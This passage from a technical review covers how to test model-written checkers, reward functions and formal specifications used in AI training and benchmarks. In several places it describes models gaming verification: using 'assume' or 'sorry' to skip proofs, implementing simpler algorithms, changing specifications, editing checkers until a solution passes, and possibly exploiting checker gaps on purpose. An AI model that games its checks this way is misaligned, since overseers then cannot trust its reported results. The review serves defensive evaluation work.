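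Results were similar for two other small models, both in where the leaks occurred and in how the rewarded errors arose. Zhang also trained these models for 800 steps and again found no growth, but the test on one of them was too weak to rule growth out.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and measured how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This predicted well which tasks would produce false rewards during training. On tasks where any sampled program had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

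False acceptances ruined training in one study and barely mattered in the other, probably because Egashira's faults were the same on every problem, so one habit earned a reward everywhere. In MBPP, each weak set of tests accepts particular wrong programs for its own task, and learning to write one of them doesn't help with the next task. Model-written checkers could have either kind of fault. If one model writes thousands of checkers and makes the same omission in many of them, the result could be closer to that of Egashira's experiment.

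Zhang's result also covers only short tasks and models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. More capable models working on longer tasks have more opportunity to find gaps in a checker and exploit them deliberately. Zhang looked for signs of deliberate cheating in the rewarded programs and found none.

### Training on tasks and checkers that a model wrote

Some training systems now have a model write the tasks as well as the checkers. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, describe a system from Apple called SynthAPI, which produced 458,752 tasks. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro does the following:

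1. It writes an instruction for a simulated app, such as buying a red mug in an online shop.
2. It writes a checker that examines the app's database and any answer the agent gives.
3. It fills the database with the records that the task needs, along with irrelevant ones.
4. It writes a program that carries out the task.

The system keeps a task only if the checker rejects the database before the program runs and accepts it afterward. This removes checkers that always accept or always reject.

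The checker then decides what goes into the training data. Another model, GLM-5.2, makes up to four attempts at each task. The system keeps the first attempt that the checker accepts and discards the task if it rejects all four. Smaller models learn to imitate the kept attempts. This method doesn't use rewards, but the checker's false acceptances still add bad examples to the data, and its false rejections remove good ones.

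This could remove a valid method. Suppose a checker like the one in the bank example gets through the filter because Gemini's own program doesn't use the missing query. Suppose also that GLM's attempts are all valid and each has a three in four chance of including the query. The chance that at least one of four attempts passes is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%, so the task will probably stay in the data. But none of the examples kept for it will include the query, and a model trained on them might learn not to look up a customer's history.

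The filter is also weaker than it looks because Gemini can see the checker while writing the program that must pass it. If the checker includes an unnecessary requirement, Gemini can write the program to meet it. If the checker and the program rest on the same misreading of the instruction, the program will still pass.

Models trained on this data still scored an average of 30.5 percentage points higher on three tool-use benchmarks than models trained on an earlier large collection, in which a language model had simulated the tools' responses. This comparison doesn't show how many of the checkers were wrong, or how much better the results would have been with correct ones.

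Other systems add further filters. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), the model must supply a correct solution and three examples of failure, and the checker must accept the solution and reject the failures. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that built 1,827 environments for training a large open model. If the checker rejects the agent's solution, the agent changes the solution or the checker until the solution passes. This repairs faulty checkers, but it can also make a sound checker accept a wrong solution.

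Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, also require at least two successes in five independent attempts by an agent. This is a better test of whether a checker accepts different routes, because the agent chooses its own. In the bank example, where only one valid attempt in four avoids the missing query, the chance of at least two passes in five is

1 − 0.75⁵ − 5 × 0.25 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 37%

so this filter would remove the faulty task 63% of the time. However, it would remove a sound but difficult task just as often if the agent succeeded at it only one time in four. The remaining tasks would then be easier on average than the ones the system started with. The attempts also can't reveal a false acceptance, since the checker itself decides which of them succeeded.

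All these filters test whether the checker agrees with particular solutions, but a checker can agree with the reference solution without testing what the instruction requires. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a separate stage that examines each checker for this problem and repairs it.

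## How to test a checker before relying on it

A checker is a program, so a pipeline can test it by running it on work that someone has already judged. A handful of cases will expose the most common faults, but estimating how often the checker is wrong takes many more.

### A procedure

The order of these steps matters, because a checker's rejections mean little until it has accepted something.

1. Trace every condition to the specification. For each line that can reject work, find the sentence in the task, the tool definitions or the environment's rules that requires it. This exposes conditions the model invented.
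2. Run the checker on a solution known to be correct. This exposes checkers that reject everything.
3. Change something the task leaves open, such as the order of the steps, and run the checker again. This exposes checkers that accept only one method.
4. Break one requirement at a time. This exposes missing conditions. If a solution breaks two requirements at once, the checker may reject it for one and have no test for the other.
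5. Run the checker twice on the same work from the same starting state. This exposes verdicts that depend on chance, timing or leftovers from an earlier run.
6. Record a crash or timeout as no verdict. This exposes checkers that turn their own failures into a pass or a fail.

A model can help with the tracing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model compares the instruction with the evaluation script and looks for mismatches and gaps in coverage. But someone has to confirm what it reports by running the checker. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an auditing model reported 723 suspected faults in the checkers for 82 agent tasks, and only 158 remained after another model reviewed them. The researchers built test solutions for 70 of these, which confirmed 36 faults and refuted 2. Nearly all the other tests were inconclusive.

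People who don't test a checker on a known correct solution may blame the model for the checker's faults. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults that developers found in the checkers for their own suite of coding tasks. Of these, 24 made a checker reject correct work and 2 made one accept incorrect work. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case. They then started solving every case themselves, exactly as the specification instructs, to see whether a correct solution could pass.

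A checker can accept every correct solution it is tested on and still contain a fault. Yin and colleagues describe a checker written by Qwen3.7 Plus that treated an omitted argument as empty, although the documentation gave a default value for it. All the correct solutions in its self-tests supplied the argument, so none of them exposed the mistake.

Breaking requirements one at a time is especially important for human-written checkers, which tend to be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues took correct solutions to 146 airline and banking tasks from an established benchmark and removed a step or slightly changed a value. On 33 tasks, the official checker accepted at least one of these faulty solutions, and it caught only 53% of them on average. On another 23, an agent that did nothing got full marks. Model-written checkers were usually too strict instead. The checkers written by the researchers'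 own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing conditions and varying permitted details, but they did not measure whether this advice leads to better checkers. The Veritas experiments offer a little evidence on a related idea. Zhang and colleagues had their system test each new checker on made-up wrong solutions, but dropped the step because it didn't improve results enough. That would make sense if the main problem is false rejection, which only correct solutions can expose.

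### Verifier4Verifier and the excluded tasks

Before scoring models on VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues audited their own test cases and the checkers that came with the original benchmarks. The audit, called Verifier4Verifier, has six parts:

- **Replay:** run the checker on every test case and compare its verdict with the intended label.
- **Repeatability:** run it again from the same state and confirm that the verdict doesn't change.
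- **Provenance:** link each recorded verdict to the exact test case and version of the checker that produced it.
- **Consistency:** look for cases that give the checker identical information but have opposite labels, since no checker could get both right.
- **Trivial baselines:** confirm that the cases would expose a checker that always accepts, one that always rejects and one that accepts only the reference solution.
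- **Mutation testing:** alter one condition in the checker and see whether the verdict on any test case changes.

Mutation testing shows whether the test cases are good enough. The constraint check in the opening example accepts two numbers if their greatest common divisor (GCD) is 6 and their least common multiple (LCM) is 126. The five pairs in that example look like a reasonable set of tests, but deleting either condition changes none of the five verdicts. In all the pairs that pass or fail there, the product is 756, so the GCD is 6 exactly when the LCM is 126. Two more pairs would detect the deletions:

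| Pair | Both conditions | GCD condition deleted | LCM condition deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 1, 126 | rejects | accepts | rejects |

Yin and colleagues made 1,410 alterations of this kind, and their test cases detected all of them. A crash didn't count as detection, because both versions of the checker had to return a verdict.

Altering a checker's existing conditions can't reveal that a condition is missing. For example, the constraint check doesn't test for the smallest sum, and a case such as 6 and 126 is needed to expose that gap.

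The audit led Yin and colleagues to exclude 45 of the 267 tasks they had collected from established benchmarks, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench. They dropped 35 of the Terminal-Bench tasks because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In another, the checker looked for an alert in a web browser but passed the work if the browser failed to start. In the remaining task, the checker gave opposite verdicts on the same work.

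Of the other eight excluded tasks, five were function-calling tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules on default arguments, and three were code repairs. The checker for the repairs misread some test output and gave full marks when the test report was empty, so a solution that changed nothing could pass. Human-written checkers therefore need the same audit as model-written ones, even in widely used benchmarks.

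### Estimating the two rates

Running a checker on examples labelled by a person or by reference tests gives an estimate of how often it is wrong. The examples should come from the solver whose work it will check, because other solvers may not make the errors that this solver and the checker share. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct examples the checker accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong examples it rejects.

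With few examples, these estimates are rough. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the real rate. If the checker is right on x of n examples, and r = x/n, the 95% interval is

[r + z²/(2n) ± z·√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. Suppose a checker accepts 18 of 20 correct answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones.

| Rate | Right verdicts | Estimate | 95% interval |
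|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 18 of 20 | 90% | 69.9% to 97.2% |
| TNR | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9% to 100% |

Although the checker accepted no wrong answers in testing, it might still accept up to 16% of them. This matters more when the solver is often wrong. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and the solver is right 70% of the time, at least 93% of the accepted answers should be correct. If the solver is right only 10% of the time, the share could be as low as 38%.

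Ruling out a small error rate takes many examples. A checker would have to reject 73 wrong answers without a mistake to bring the upper limit on its false acceptance rate down to 5%, and about 380 to bring it down to 1%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found no errors in 24 rejections by the WorkArena benchmark's checkers. By the same calculation, up to 14% of such rejections could still be wrong.

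Across five benchmarks, the same study found that 15.3% of the rejections it examined were wrong, with an interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. This figure does not measure the share of correct work that the checkers reject. Estimating that share requires a sample of correct work, including work the checkers accepted.

The interval also assumes that the examples are independent. If a model writes a new checker for each task, one bad checker can reject every correct solution to its task. Nine solutions to one task then provide little more information than one solution would, so it is better to test a few solutions to each of many tasks.

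### Fitting checks to labelled examples

Labelled examples can also help build a checker. *AutoPyVerifier* starts with outputs marked correct or wrong and searches for a small set of Python checks that reproduces those labels. A model first writes several sets. At each of 20 steps, the search selects a promising set and shows the model some of the outputs that set misjudged. The model diagnoses the problem and writes up to three revised sets.

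The search scores each set of functions by F1, which combines precision and recall. It adds a bonus for sets it has rarely explored and another for sets that correctly classify more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the wrong ones. It subtracts points for each extra function. The final sets contained one to six functions.

Five models each built checks for four benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, function calls and instruction following. On the GPT-4.1 outputs used in the search, F1 improved over the first set of checks by a median of about 22 points and a maximum of 55.0. With the same checks on outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median improvement was about 15 points. Four of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark showed no improvement or got worse.

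The results on GPT-4.1's outputs probably overstate how well the checks work, because the search used those same outputs and labels. The search could keep a check that fit these examples by chance but would fail on others. The Gemini outputs are a better test, but they come from the same benchmark problems. A stricter test would run the final checks only once, on new problems.

A higher F1 score doesn't always mean a better checker, either. On the instruction-following benchmark, the F1 of GPT-5.4 mini's checks rose from 25.7 to 39.5. GPT-4.1 got 34.7% of these tasks right, so if the reported F1 is an average over correct and wrong outputs, accepting everything would score about 26 and rejecting everything about 40. The search therefore seems to have replaced checks that accepted everything with checks that rejected everything, and neither can tell correct work from wrong. Reporting TPR and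 TNR separately would have shown this.

### Whether a proof is genuine

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification for every input the specification allows. A valid proof therefore covers any important inputs that tests might have missed. But a model can get the verifier to accept a program without a real proof, and a model that writes the specification can make mistakes in it.

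*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models expert-written specifications for 77 textbook algorithms and had them write the programs and proofs in Dafny, Verus and Lean, three systems for machine-checked proofs. A language model then judged whether each verified program used the requested algorithm. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's programs passed the verifier, but only 40.3% also passed this second check. In Lean, the second check reduced GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate from 23.4% to 11.7%.

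Some of the rejected programs used commands such as `assume` or `sorry`, which make the system accept a statement without proof. Others had valid proofs but implemented a simpler algorithm, for example by leaving out a step that makes a data structure faster. These simpler programs met the specification because it described only the result, not the method. If the method matters, the specification or another check has to cover it.

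*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (October 2026) uses a program verifier to train models and adds a separate integrity audit. The audit extracts the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also looks for unproved assumptions and for commands that exclude code from verification. The rewards are set so that cheating never pays:

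| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

Partial proofs earn credit for the share of required statements that the verifier can prove. Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's verification rate on new Dafny programming tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward, the rate reached 71.0%.

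The audit ensures that the model doesn't change the specification, but not that the specification is right. A proof also applies only to the program it was written for. In another experiment, the model had to repair a code repository and write a separate program that captured the required behaviour and could be verified. After training, 88.1% of the separate programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's own tests.

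### Whether the specification is right

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

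*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes. Agents wrote specifications for 581 programming-contest problems. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejected every invalid input and wrong output. The tests included cases that contestants had devised to break each other's programs.

| Model | Correct specifications |
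|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% |

The lower scores partly reflect specifications that didn't compile. Stronger models also wrote specifications that were too lenient. Codex's specifications accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but also rejected everything they should on only 57.8%.

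A model could solve a problem without being able to specify it. Codex wrote correct ordinary Python programs for 153 of 187 problems on which its specification was wrong. Reading the specification was an unreliable way to find the errors. When Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Seeing a faulty program can mislead a model that writes a specification, just as it can mislead one that writes tests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty C programs along with the original requirements. Each model wrote a specification that matched the requirement for about a quarter of the programs. The true share may be higher, since the automatic tests couldn't classify many of the more complex specifications. The models also had extended reasoning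 switched off.

Few faulty programs passed verification, partly because few programs of any kind did. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 33 of the 903 faulty programs (3.7%) and 126 of 500 correct ones (25.2%). If 70 of 100 programs are correct, these rates mean about 94% of the accepted programs are correct, but so are about 64% of the rejected ones. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that the program is wrong.

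Most of GPT-5.5's false acceptances came from specifications that described the program's faulty behaviour. Hiding the code, as with ordinary tests, makes correct programs harder to verify, because the proof depends on details of how the program works. When GPT-5.5 was given only the requirement and the function's signature, the share of correct programs it could verify fell from 25.2% to 10.4%.

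The procedure for testing checkers also works for specifications. Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it on correct and wrong cases. For some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues deleted the parts of the specification one at a time and confirmed that each deletion let unintended behaviour through, much as in mutation testing. *Vero* (2026) allows an agent to submit a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that the reference solution fails it, so that a faulty task doesn't count against the agent.

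When there are no test cases, translating the specification back into plain language can help check whether it matches the requirement. In Amster and colleagues' method, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful specifications, the judge was right 88% to 93% of the time across four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% when a model compared the requirement and specification directly. A variant that also showed the judge the specification had almost no advantage over direct comparison when the strongest judge was used and the direct comparison included the same guidance.

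### Choosing a test

For each situation, the table suggests the minimum testing that would catch the likely faults. These suggestions follow from the evidence in this and earlier sections, but no study has compared them with one another.

| Situation | Cheapest adequate test of the checker | When to use reference tests or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer by substitution | One correct answer to a similar problem, one near miss and one incomplete answer | The code can't test whether the answer is complete, or the question has more than one reading |
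| Choosing between programs | Find inputs on which the leading programs differ, and work out the expected outputs from the task | Use reference tests if they exist; ask a person if the task doesn't settle the expected output |
| Checking an agent's work | A correct solution, a permitted variation, an attempt that does nothing, and one failure for each requirement | No correct solution passes, or the rules don't say which actions are allowed |
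| Using one checker on many answers | Labelled answers from the same solver, with separate intervals for TPR and TNR | The sample is too small to rule out an unacceptable error rate |
| Supplying training rewards | All the tests for an agent's work, plus a review of rewarded attempts throughout training | Reward rises but results on separate reference tests don't |
| Proving that a program is correct | Search for unproved assumptions, confirm that the specification is unchanged, and run it on correct and wrong cases | A model wrote the specification and an error would be costly; a person should approve it before anyone relies on the proof |
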